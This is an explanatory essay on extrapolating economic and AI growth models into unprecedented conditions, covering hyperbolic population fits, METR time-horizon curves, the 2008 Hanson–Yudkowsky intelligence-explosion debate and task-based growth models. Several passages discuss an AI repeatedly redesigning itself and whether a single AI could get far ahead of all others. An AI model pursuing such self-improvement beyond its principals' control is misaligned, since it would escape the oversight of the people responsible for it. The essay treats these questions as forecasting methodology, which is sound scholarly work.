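# Criteria for Extrapolating Economic and AI Models into Unfamiliar Conditions

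## What is extrapolation, and why do good models disagree outside their data?

Extrapolation means using a model in conditions outside those it was built or tested in. A demographer who extends a population curve fifty years forward is extrapolating, and so is a doctor who expects a drug tested on adults to work in children. Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers extrapolate when they ask what would happen if machines could do most work, since nobody has observed such an economy. Their answers range from growth of a few percent a year, much as now, to growth many times faster. Some members of each group have accused the other of trusting its own theories only when they suit the conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about which models to trust in unprecedented situations, and the question is still open.

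### Models and their range of fit

A model is a simplified description of how some quantities depend on others. "Output grows by the same percentage every year" is a model. The unspecified percentage is a parameter, a number the modeller sets, usually by finding the value that brings the model closest to the observations. Statisticians call this fitting. A common method, least squares, finds the parameter values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data.

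A model's range of fit is the set of conditions its data cover. For a growth curve, this includes the span of years and everything that stayed roughly the same during them, such as the kinds of technology in use. Estimating a value inside the range is interpolation. Given censuses for 1990 and 2000, almost any smooth curve through the neighbouring points gives about the same population for 1995, because data on both sides constrain the curve. Beyond the last observation, there are data on only one side. The number of years past the data is a poor measure of how far outside the range a forecast lies, because next year may resemble the last thirty in every respect that matters or may bring something none of them contained.

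### Two growth curves

Two models can describe an economy whose output is 1 today and is growing at 2 percent a year. In an exponential model, the growth rate stays at 2 percent. In a hyperbolic model, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so it is 4 percent when output is 2 and 10 percent when output is 5. Writing Y for output and t for years from now, the exponential model is dY/dt = 0.02Y, which gives Y = e^(0.02t). The hyperbolic model is dY/dt = 0.02Y², which gives Y = 1/(1 − 0.02t). Both models have one parameter, 0.02, and start from the same output and growth rate.

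| Years from now | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.105 | 1.111 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite |

After five years the two economies differ by about half a percent, which a one percent error in measuring output would hide. After forty years the hyperbolic economy is more than twice the size of the exponential one. Exponential output doubles about every 35 years, while hyperbolic output takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25. Because each hyperbolic doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 50 years.

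No real economy becomes infinite, so the hyperbolic model must fail before year 50. This does not imply that it fails before year 40, or that the exponential model is right in the meantime.

Five years of noisy data leave both models underconstrained, because each fits the observations no better than another model that gives quite different results elsewhere. A close fit rules out only the curves that fit badly, and there are usually many that fit well. Waiting would help, since the gap is about 12 percent by year 20, but people often need the forecast for a decision in year 5.

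### A hyperbola fitted to human population

This has happened with real data. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The usual theory at the time was that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles. *Doomsday* proposed that people can communicate and so work together against nature, which makes their percentage growth rate rise with their numbers. Its formula was N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where N is population and t₀ is the date at which it becomes infinite. A least-squares fit gave k = 0.990, which is nearly the hyperbolic model above, where k is 1. It put t₀ at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The formula typically differed from the data by about 7 percent.

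That is a good fit for two thousand years of rough estimates. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Napoleon, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years. They pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last observation, which was true in years, but in population they were extrapolating from about 3 billion people to infinity. They also reported that the same formula, run backwards, puts the first human 200 billion years ago, which is before the universe existed.

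IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the curve came closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it only around 1993. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion. The economist Javier Birchenall, cited in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks the error was treating a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law, and finds nothing wrong with the mathematics. Economists would say that the link between population size and growth was not structural, meaning that it changed when circumstances did.

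Even someone sure that growth was hyperbolic had reason to doubt the date. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette fitted the same general kind of curve to population and economic output and got 2052, plus or minus ten years. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page with an interactive version of the 1960 formula, gives k = 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 as another reasonable fit, though only by eye. The original margin of five and a half years covered only the uncertainty that would remain if the formula and fitting method were right. It left out the much larger uncertainty about whether they were right.

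The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the system completes at a stated success rate. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to these measurements, using results up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model since superseded. All four match the data about equally well. With steady exponential growth, AI reaches a 50 percent success rate on tasks of 125 human years in mid-2032, on average. With a quadratic curve, which accelerates, it does so at the end of 2029. With a curve that levels off, it almost never reaches that level.

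Testing models on data they were not fitted to can sometimes break such ties. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research institute Epoch AI fitted each candidate curve to part of the data and checked how well it predicted the rest. On three of four measures of AI capability, a single straight trend since 2023 predicted worse than curves with a speed-up, and two separate straight trends, one after the other, predicted best. This is evidence about the past, and it leaves open whether a third trend will follow. The measurements can also change. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent, and those of older systems by less.

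### Three choices in any extrapolation

Extrapolating requires choosing a model, deciding what to hold fixed, and assigning the new case to an existing category. The data don't fully determine any of these choices, so someone who wants a particular answer can choose in ways that favor it.

The choice of model often depends on the choice of data. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while the growth of total world output has sped up greatly over 10,000 years. A forecaster who starts with 19th-century data will tend to fit an exponential curve. A forecaster who starts with the first farmers will tend to fit something like a hyperbola, as the economist David Roodman did with a model that gave a 50 percent chance of world growth reaching 30 percent a year or more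 by 2043. Both starting dates can be defended, so it is easy for forecasters to choose the one that gives the result they prefer and believe they chose it on its merits.

Deciding what to hold fixed can matter more than the equations. In semi-endogenous growth theories, new ideas get steadily harder to find, so steady growth requires ever more people looking for them. If population growth is held at its historical rate, output grows at roughly 3 percent a year, as Erdil and Besiroglu set out in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). But if more output leads to more people, as *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* puts it, those people find more ideas, output rises further, and growth accelerates. This feedback loop seems to have operated for most of history, and it broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems can stand in for researchers,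 output can buy more of them and restart the loop. The same theory can therefore predict steady or explosive growth, depending on whether the forecaster ties the number of researchers to the number of humans. Fixing that number can look cautious, and letting it rise while ignoring energy supply and regulation can look like following the theory, but either can be a way to get the answer the forecaster prefers.

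The question of category is whether, for instance, an AI system counts as labour or as capital, the economist's word for machines, buildings and other equipment. A textbook formula shows how much hangs on it. Let output be K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour, and let the wage be what one extra worker adds to output. Now let AI arrive in great quantity:

- Count it as capital, and let capital grow eightfold. Output doubles, and so does the wage.
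- Count it as labour, and let labour grow eightfold. Output quadruples and the wage halves.
- Count it as labour, and let ordinary capital grow eightfold too, as investors build equipment for the new workers to use. Output rises eightfold and the wage ends where it began.

A writer can call AI a tool to reassure workers or a workforce to alarm them without making an algebraic mistake, because the formula and the factor of eight are the same either way.

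Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re* (2025) that the words "labour" and "capital" mislead people about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the work people can do. He contends that many trained economists have one set of intuitions about labour and another about capital, and that AGI would fit neither. Commenters disagree about how to classify it instead. One economist prefers to divide inputs into hardware (physical work) and software (information processing), whether a human or a machine supplies them. Another commenter would count AGI as human capital, the skills that people carry with them. A third, defending economists in general, thinks the real disagreement is over whether such systems are coming soon.

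### Motive and warrant

An extrapolation is convenient if its author chose the model, knowingly or not, for the conclusion it gives. The model includes what the author held fixed and how the author classified the new thing. The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer calls a related habit in economics "theoretical cherry picking", a phrase that Foss (2014) singles out in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*. Pfleiderer's paper, *Chameleons*, is about models that rest on dubious assumptions but whose conclusions people apply to the real economy without enough criticism.

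All of this can happen without dishonesty. A researcher may run only one analysis and report it faithfully, but would have run a different one if the first result had looked wrong.

It is hard to measure how often motive influences the choice, and the best-known attempt is disputed. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 71 teams the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams' 1,253 models produced results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the experiment in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and reported that teams in favour of immigration tended to find more positive effects, with five research design decisions accounting for about two-thirds of the difference. In *Fragile Evidence for an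 Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) traced this pattern to a coding error that had dropped 80 data points from four teams. When they restored those points, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. This criticism doesn't affect the finding that results varied widely, even among teams working within the range of their data, but it makes motive a much less certain explanation.

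Auspurg and Brüderl responded by looking for what was wrong with the analysis, without asking why anyone might want to find bias among researchers. The motive for choosing a model is separate from its warrant, which is the reason to think the model holds in the target, the situation one wants to predict. A convenient choice may therefore still be correct.

Pfleiderer and his critics disagree about what justifies relying on a model. Pfleiderer would screen models against what people already know about the world before taking them seriously. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, would subject even suspect models to rigorous empirical tests. Their rule is more open-minded, but it is hard to apply to an economy nobody has seen, because the decisive test cannot take place until the forecast is no longer needed.

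Von Foerster's motive for publishing his population forecast explains neither its early success nor its later failure. Time (1960) reported that he did not really believe humanity would breed itself to infinity, and the date on which his curve reached infinity was his own 115th birthday. He wanted to stir up an argument about population control. His curve nevertheless outperformed more sober projections for two decades, and it eventually failed because people had fewer children.

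A forecaster's motive affects how much their choice of curve counts as evidence. When an informed person with no stake in the answer picks one of four curves that fit equally well, outsiders may reasonably treat the choice as weak evidence for that curve. If the person picked it for its conclusion, the choice is no evidence at all, and the curve is no better or worse supported than the other three. Learning that a forecaster chose a hyperbola for its drama is therefore a good reason to check the forecaster's work, but it is not evidence for the exponential.

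## What criterion did Hanson and Yudkowsky argue about in 2008?

Robin Hanson wanted to analyze unprecedented situations using models that many researchers had already tested on familiar cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such models can leave out whatever makes the new situation different. He also asked Hanson to say how much testing was enough and to hold his own models to the same standard.

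Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about an "intelligence explosion" in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. In an intelligence explosion, an AI repeatedly improves its own design, using each better design to produce the next. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Hanson thought they agreed on much else, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that long-term trends are only suggestive. He attributed their remaining disagreement to the "abstractions" each relied on, meaning concepts or models that keep some details and drop others.

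*Engelbart as UberTool?* (Hanson, 2008) begins with a real team that had tried to speed up its own progress. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help people build better tools. His team's 1968 demonstration introduced the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. Hanson asked what odds anyone should have given this team of taking over the world. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community, and asked why a self-improving AI would be different. Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. He argued that people had invented many tools but had not yet redesigned the brain that invented them.

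### Inside and outside views

An outside view is a prediction based on how similar cases turned out, while an inside view is based on the causes at work in the particular case. Someone planning a new kitchen can ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took, or add up the time for each step, which usually gives a shorter estimate.

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky argued that the best forecasting method depends on the problem. If every part is precisely predictable, as with the first moon rocket, people can calculate an outcome they have never seen. If the problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic, the outside view does better. But if the underlying causes change, he thought the outside view fails too, because people end up arguing about which past cases are similar. He thought this left only a "weak" inside view, which means picturing the causes and drawing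 loose conclusions only where the arguments strongly favor one side. For example, someone using it could conclude that progress should speed up, but not that the doubling time should halve.

Hanson's outside view started from four events: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Each brought a sudden jump to faster growth. Extending the series, he expected that another jump would be substantially overdue within a century, and that after it the economy would double every week to month. Yudkowsky asked why these jumps had happened and whether the same causes were still at work. He also asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series stopped. Hanson put the probability of that between a quarter and a half.

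Hanson also disliked the contrast between "surface" trends and "deep" causes. He pointed out that a hammer's length and head mass determine how hard it hits, while its texture and colour determine how it looks on a wall. Neither set of features is deep in itself, and which one matters depends on the purpose. He claimed that research on innovation and economic growth had identified the features that matter for the arrival of machine minds. Selecting features for a purpose describes what both men were doing better than the contrast between surface and deep does, since Yudkowsky's causal stories also leave out most details. But it does not help much in choosing between them, because they disagreed about which features were relevant.

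### Test near, apply far

Hanson named his rule in *Test Near, Apply Far*, on 3 December. He argued that people can invent new theories far too easily, so the existence of a theory is little reason to believe it. People need data and competing theories to tell which theories are useful, and both are plentiful only for things close at hand. They must therefore mostly rely on ideas that have already worked nearby when they reason about distant matters. Under his rule, someone who explains the huge voids in distant space by a new kind of matter should first try to find or make some of it here.

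Hanson called abstractions that had been through this process "vetted." He thought growth theory qualified because hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing its models with data and with each other. He said that vetting is a lower standard than verification.

Requiring forecasters to use existing models, rather than build new ones for the occasion, gives them less freedom to shape a model to the conclusion they want. Hanson did not stress this advantage. Forecasters still have some freedom, because they can choose among many existing models.

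Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have used Hanson's rule to foresee human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson answered that it was hard to know what evidence observers at that time would have had, and that some might not have had enough to make a decent forecast. His answer implies that the rule can miss some of the most important events in history.

Another method might not have caught them either. Yudkowsky admitted that if he had watched the first self-copying molecule in a tidal pool, he might have expected it to stop at the pool's edge. A fair test of a method also has to count false alarms as well as misses. Hanson's example was the business plans of the dot-com era, which made "hockey-stick" forecasts of slow sales followed by a steep climb. Nearly every such plan had a coherent story behind it, but very few million-dollar investments return billions.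 Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law rules out the climb. Both points are correct, because explosive success is possible, but describing how it would happen is weak evidence that it will.

### Categories that contain the conclusion

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky wrote that calling brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" nearly completes the argument by itself, because it then seems natural to expect AI to behave like the others. He asked how AI had come to be grouped with them.

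Yudkowsky contrasted two ways of predicting that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. One is to note that Socrates is human and that other humans who drank it died. The other is to know that a chemical in hemlock blocks signals from nerves to muscles, and that it would do so in a body like his. The chemical argument could work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. He added that people already use causal reasoning when they decide which cases belong together, so an outside view depends on an inside view that its user may not have stated.

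Hanson replied that his list of past events was not arbitrary, because they all shared a sudden speed-up in growth from an expanded feedback loop, and economists had long studied systems like that. A few weeks later he raised the same objection to Yudkowsky's preferred comparisons for self-improving AI, which were the origins of life and of human minds. He asked why anyone should accept those cases instead.

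The forecast depends heavily on the choice of precedents. Farming and industry spread to many peoples, and Hanson thought information had leaked more easily in these transitions than in earlier ones. A forecaster who uses them as precedents will expect many groups to share in an AI boom. The first form of life seems to have left no trace of any rivals, so a forecaster who uses it will expect a single winner. Neither man had an independent way to show that his list of precedents was right.

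### Moore's law read three ways

In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, posted the day after Hanson's rule, Yudkowsky objected that past data leave even vetted models underconstrained. His main example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It could describe:

- how computing power grows with calendar time;
- how it grows with investment in factories and research, which has itself been growing even faster;
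- how it grows with the amount of thinking that human researchers do, at human speed.

All three descriptions fit the past fifty years, because time, money and research effort rose together. They imply different rates of progress if the researchers are programs running on the latest chips. Under the calendar description, progress continues at the same pace, but if the pace depends on how much thinking researchers get done, progress speeds up with every new chip.

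Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about a theory in which new ideas come from combining old ones three at a time. Since 100 ideas can be combined in 161,700 ways, the theory implies that the world has far more ideas than people to explore them. He observed that the theory's predictions depended only on this conclusion. Data that fit those predictions support every other theory with plenty of ideas equally well, so they provide no evidence that ideas come in threes.

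Hanson asked whether he was meant to conclude that growth economics was useless, or just no better than any other source of abstractions. He then examined Yudkowsky's own claim that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns in building brains. Yudkowsky didn't know whether anyone had studied the question, but pointed out that a human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson thought this was far from sufficient, and he was right, because a single comparison between two species fits many theories of how hard it is to improve a brain. Yudkowsky's claim was therefore underconstrained too. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to be less sure of any one model, including his own.

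### Hanson's 1998 model

As a test, Yudkowsky then asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have gone the same way after 1970 if computers had become able to run a human-equivalent researcher that year. He also asked which vetted abstractions Hanson would use to find out.

Hanson pointed to a paper he had written ten years earlier. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, started from a standard growth model, in which output is

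Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to each input. The added assumption is that L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace it. At first such machines cost too much, so U is zero. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy machine workers in large numbers.

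Before that point, the model's steady growth rate is

(growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × rate of fall in computer prices) / (1 − β − γ).

Hanson set α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. He assumed that technology grows by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years (a continuous fall of about 35 percent a year). The formula then gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, close to the world economy's recent growth rate, and output doubles every 16 years. After machine workers arrive, the weight on labour moves from people to computers, so α becomes zero and γ becomes 0.27. The numerator rises about fivefold, the denominator falls by about half, and growth jumps to 45 percent a year. Output then doubles every 18 months.

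Only part of this calculation had been tested against past data. The data support the 4.3 percent figure, because Hanson chose parameters that reproduce it. The 45 percent figure depends on the assumptions that machines can replace people one for one and that investors can add machine workers as fast as they like. Hanson acknowledged this, describing the paper as using standard tools to model "a non-standard economic assumption".

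The paper also includes a variation in which growth speeds up far more. In the main model technology is exogenous, meaning that it improves at a rate set from outside, however fast the economy grows. In the variation it is endogenous, because people get better at making things as they make more of them, which economists call learning by doing. Hanson chose settings that again gave a doubling time of 16 years, then shifted a little of labour's weight from humans to machines. Lowering the human weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24 the model had no steady growth rate, and growth kept accelerating.

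Hanson kept the exogenous version "to remain conservative". He explained in *Re*, an October 1998 message to a mailing list, that economists agreed less about how to model endogenous growth and that he wanted to avoid being accused of having "cooked" his large speed-up (Hanson, 1998).

So Hanson had chosen his model partly for its conclusion, but he chose one that made his case harder to argue. That is sound practice for showing that machine intelligence would have at least a large effect. If even the cautious version gives tenfold faster growth, critics can't blame the result on a favorable choice of growth theory. But a cautious lower estimate is no evidence that growth would stay near it. Hanson needed other evidence to argue against runaway growth, and in 2008 he pointed out that economies usually contain dozens of factors that speed each other up, yet the economy as a whole has usually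 grown exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

### A hundred researchers or a hundred times the speed?

Yudkowsky had known of the paper since 1998, when he replied to its announcement in *Re* by setting his "personal objections" aside and recommending another author's work (Yudkowsky 1998). He read it in 2008 and objected that it had no minds faster than human ones. He said it only made human-like labour cheaper and treated Moore's law as an outside force. This describes the main model fairly but, as Hanson told him, overlooks the learning-by-doing variation.

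Hanson defended the treatment of speed by appealing to economic convention. He wrote that the simplest models should have one quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. A modeller who uses that single quantity to represent only speed is implicitly holding everything else about the workers constant.

Yudkowsky answered that nine women can't have a baby in one month. Software managers know that adding people to a project is much less useful than adding time. He suggested that science advances when researchers pick the best ideas of each generation and build on them. Adding researchers improves the best idea in a generation, while making researchers faster lets them get through more generations.

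His suggestion implies a large difference. Suppose each researcher has one idea per generation, and the value of ideas follows an exponential distribution, so most are poor and a few are very good. The best of 100 ideas is then expected to be worth about 5.2 times as much as an average idea, and the best of 10,000 about 9.8 times as much. Having 100 times as many researchers therefore less than doubles the progress made in a generation. Running the original 100 researchers 100 times faster gives 100 generations in the time one used to take. Other assumptions about ideas would change the ratio, but a model that counts only total labour would always treat the two cases as equal.

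Yudkowsky then argued that making chips 100 times faster would have at least as strong an effect as speeding up time by a factor of 100. A laboratory with the faster chips could run the same researchers 100 times as fast, run 100 times as many, or do some of each, and it would pick whatever worked best.

This holds only if nothing but thinking takes time. Chip researchers also have to build factories and wait for test results, and faster thought, unlike a speedup of time itself, doesn't make a furnace heat up sooner. Yudkowsky had found a gap in Hanson's model, but his own lower limit was too high for any research that depends on slow physical work.

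Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably give workers' speed its own effect on research. He later added that companies such as Intel trade off workers' speed against their pay and experience, so a model in which only speed matters also misses a lot.

### The demand for a stated criterion

Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions a vetted model can take on before it no longer counts as vetted. He also asked whether his own version of a standard model would be as good as Hanson's if he changed it no more than Hanson had, but added faster researchers. He argued that a standard that excludes ideas for being too easy to invent must apply to everyone, or it will only exclude models with unwelcome conclusions. Finally, he asked whether Hanson knew his own criterion and could "say it aloud for all to hear".

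The question was how far a model can be applied beyond the conditions in which it was tested before the tests stop supporting it. Hanson replied with his point about a single quantity of labour, which explains why he preferred one simple model to another but doesn't answer that question.

The convention of adding up different kinds of labour also has a weakness here, since it is safe only when it doesn't matter much which kind a firm has. Human researchers all think at roughly the same speed, so economists have had almost no data on what a hundredfold difference in speed would be worth. The convention had worked in tests where having faster researchers was much like having more of them.

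Four days later, Hanson also answered that most readers could not judge which model looked more vetted, and that the best judges were the thousands of specialists who had spent decades on models of growth. Yudkowsky objected that these specialists had experience only with humans, but said he would find it useful to ask them which specific parts of a model they considered vetted, and by what evidence. Hanson suggested asking his colleague Garrett Jones, who had already seen the 1998 paper and liked it.

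Part of Yudkowsky's demand was unreasonable. No fixed number of new assumptions ruins a model, because one bad assumption can do more harm than ten harmless ones. But a standard that comes in degrees can still be evenhanded if one asks whether each part of a model has been vetted, rather than the whole model, as his request to the specialists shows.

Yudkowsky's rival model, which he called Moore's Researchers, assumes that computing power grows exponentially with the time that researchers experience, and that the researchers run on the computers. If y is experienced time and t is calendar time, then dy/dt = e^y, and the solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. Computing power is then 1/(C − t), the same hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to population. If each doubling takes 18 months of experienced time and the researchers upgrade at every doubling, computing power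 reaches infinity in three calendar years. Yudkowsky expected computing power to follow this curve only for as long as Moore's law would otherwise have held.

| | Hanson's main 1998 model | Moore's Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Part with support from past data | Output formula and its settings, which reproduce growth of 4.3 percent a year | Steady doubling of computing power |
| New assumption | Machines replace human workers one for one | Progress keeps pace with the researchers' experienced time |
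| Held fixed | How fast computer prices fall | Everything research needs except thinking speed |
| Result | Output doubles every 18 months | Doublings take half as long each time |

Yudkowsky thought the two models were about equally constrained by experience, or that his was slightly ahead because it was simpler. Hanson's formula has been tested more, but in both models the startling result comes from an assumption that nobody had been able to test, so the label "vetted" supports Hanson's starting point more than his conclusion. Neither model addresses the question that divided the two men most, whether a single AI would get far ahead of all the others.

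### Which false assumptions matter?

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models were full of "black boxes", agents much like humans but cheaper to make. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson replied that every usable model leaves out almost everything and makes false assumptions. Physicists treat masses as points and surfaces as frictionless, and economists assume, unless they have reason not to, that people are identical, selfish, immortal and never mistaken. He wrote that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. For him, the important question was which false assumptions would mislead people most in a given case.

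Yudkowsky replied that the models left out the most important part, the ability of AIs to enlarge and redesign their own minds. Hanson thought the models could include this ability by treating parts of minds as products that firms improve and sell. He said that he and Yudkowsky had been debating all along how easy those parts are to improve.

Hanson's principle is sensible, and his 1998 paper shows how to apply it by changing an assumption and seeing how much the results change. When he reserved some jobs for humans, the doubling time rose from 18 months to 27. When he let computers take over jobs gradually, the large jump in growth remained. But when he replaced exogenous technology with learning by doing, steady growth became endless acceleration. By his own standard, then, the assumption about technology was the most likely to mislead, and he had settled for the cautious choice there.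 The paper has no similar test for thinking speed.

### Yudkowsky's tests of his own confidence

Yudkowsky accepted that leaving vetted abstractions behind is risky. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, he listed the checks he used instead. Three of them measure how strongly he believes a prediction:

- What do I think I know, and why do I think I know it?
- How worried am I that I will have to write an excuse when it fails?
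- How indignant would I be if nature ignored my argument, as if Mars had started orbiting the Sun in squares?

The question about reasons can show that a belief has no reasons behind it. The other two tests measure a feeling, and people can feel sure of something false. Outsiders also can't check these feelings, such as how indignant Yudkowsky would be. Someone who has talked himself into a convenient conclusion may pass all three tests.

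He also used what he called antipredictions, such as "You won't win the lottery," which sound bold only because people pay too much attention to one small possibility. He applied the idea to the speed of an intelligence explosion. Processors of the day could run about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. That range is narrow on a scale running from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, so he reasoned that an explosion would probably take less than a week or more than a century.

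He called this a naive version of the argument, and it has a serious flaw. Lottery tickets have equal chances because of how the draw works, but no similar mechanism makes every tenfold range of durations equally likely. Yudkowsky chose a scale on which human timescales look tiny. He had found the same mistake in Hanson's list of singularities, where the conclusion depended mostly on the choice of category.

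Other people can make more use of his advice to imagine several possible outcomes and check that the argument doesn't need every detail to be true, because they can read the separate arguments and reject them one at a time.

### What they have said since

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson's method has changed little. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he assumed by default that AI progress would look like past progress in computing and other technology. He said that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that citations to papers follow a similar pattern in every academic field. He asked people who expected AI soon for concrete outside-view models, and warned that people become too confident in simple theories when thinking about distant things.

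He also named evidence that could change his mind, namely single innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance, or important design differences between human brains and those of other primates. This comes closer to meeting Yudkowsky's demand than anything Hanson wrote about vetting in 2008, because others can look for such evidence and see whether he responds to it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo later raised a version of Hanson's challenge to Yudkowsky in a discussion of expected utility theory, a mathematical account of rational choice. Ngo argued that if the theory were as deep as Yudkowsky believed, it should have a wide range of applications, including some that nobody had thought of beforehand.

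Economists have studied both feedback loops in the 2008 argument. In a survey of growth models with AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research, so that machines can improve themselves, would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. Growth theory therefore supports Hanson's 1998 mechanism, the rapid copying of machine workers, more firmly than it supports Yudkowsky's self-improvement loop by itself.

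## How do economists choose models of an economy with advanced AI?

Economists who study advanced AI mostly adapt existing growth models. Their forecasts range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to incomes that become infinite around 2060, although many are based on versions of the same model. The gap comes mainly from assumptions about how easily one kind of work can replace another, how fast machines take over new work, and whether they will eventually do all of it.

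### Friedman's predictions and Rodrik's library

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of unrealistic models in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, because no theory's assumptions are realistic. In his example, a theory that assumes an expert billiard player works out the geometry of each shot will predict his shots well, even though he does no calculation.

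Friedman also cared about where a theory works, though people often read him as allowing any assumption. The simple formula for falling bodies assumes a vacuum. It works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather, and he thought only experience could show which objects it suits. Like Hatcher and Minford's call for rigorous tests, this is little help in forecasting an economy run by machines, because nobody yet knows which models would work for one.

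Dani Rodrik offered a different rule in his 2015 book *Economics Rules*. He described economics as a library of models, each suited to some circumstances, and said the skill lies in choosing among them. An economist should look for the critical assumptions, those that would change the answer if made more realistic, and check whether they hold in the case at hand. An assumption can be critical for one question but not for another. A tax on cigarettes raises their price whether many firms compete or one firm has a monopoly. A price cap makes competing firms sell less, but it can make a monopolist sell more. The amount of competition therefore matters much more when studying the cap than when studying the tax.

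Rodrik's rule suits unprecedented conditions better than Friedman's, because economists can sometimes check an assumption without waiting to see whether the forecast comes true. This only works when the assumption is about something they can already observe. They can find out today whether cigarette makers compete, for example, but not whether machines will ever do the last few percent of human work.

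Economists also have professional reasons to avoid such questions. Empiricrafting's 2024 essay *Sci-fi economics* points out that economics journals favour studies of past experiments and policy changes. One influential study measured how an early language model helped call-centre workers. Using the study's results to predict the effects of much better AI, which may handle the whole call, requires the unstated assumption that the future will resemble the past.

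### The task-based model

Many recent papers treat production as a collection of tasks. A car maker has to weld bodies, paint them, fit windscreens and manage the factory, and cheap welding doesn't make up for a missing windscreen. Firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever costs less, and a task is automated when it switches from workers to machines.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If Yᵢ is the output of task i, and all tasks matter equally, total output is

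Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0.5, the inner exponent is −1, and Y is the harmonic mean of the task outputs, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the outputs' reciprocals. Suppose an economy has ten tasks and ten equally able workers, each doing one task and producing 1 unit. The reciprocals add up to 10, so total output is 1. Now suppose machines start doing nine of the tasks for free, in unlimited quantities.

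- If the remaining worker carries on alone, nine of the reciprocals fall to zero and the tenth stays at 1. Total output is 10/1, or ten times what it was.
- If the nine displaced workers join the tenth, that task's output rises to 10 and its reciprocal falls to 0.1. Total output is 10/0.1, a hundredfold increase.
- If machines take over the tenth task as well, the sum of the reciprocals falls to zero and output has no limit.

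The last task is a weak link, meaning that it is hard to automate and limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Repeating the calculation with other values of σ shows that the size of the limit depends heavily on σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay put | Workers all move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

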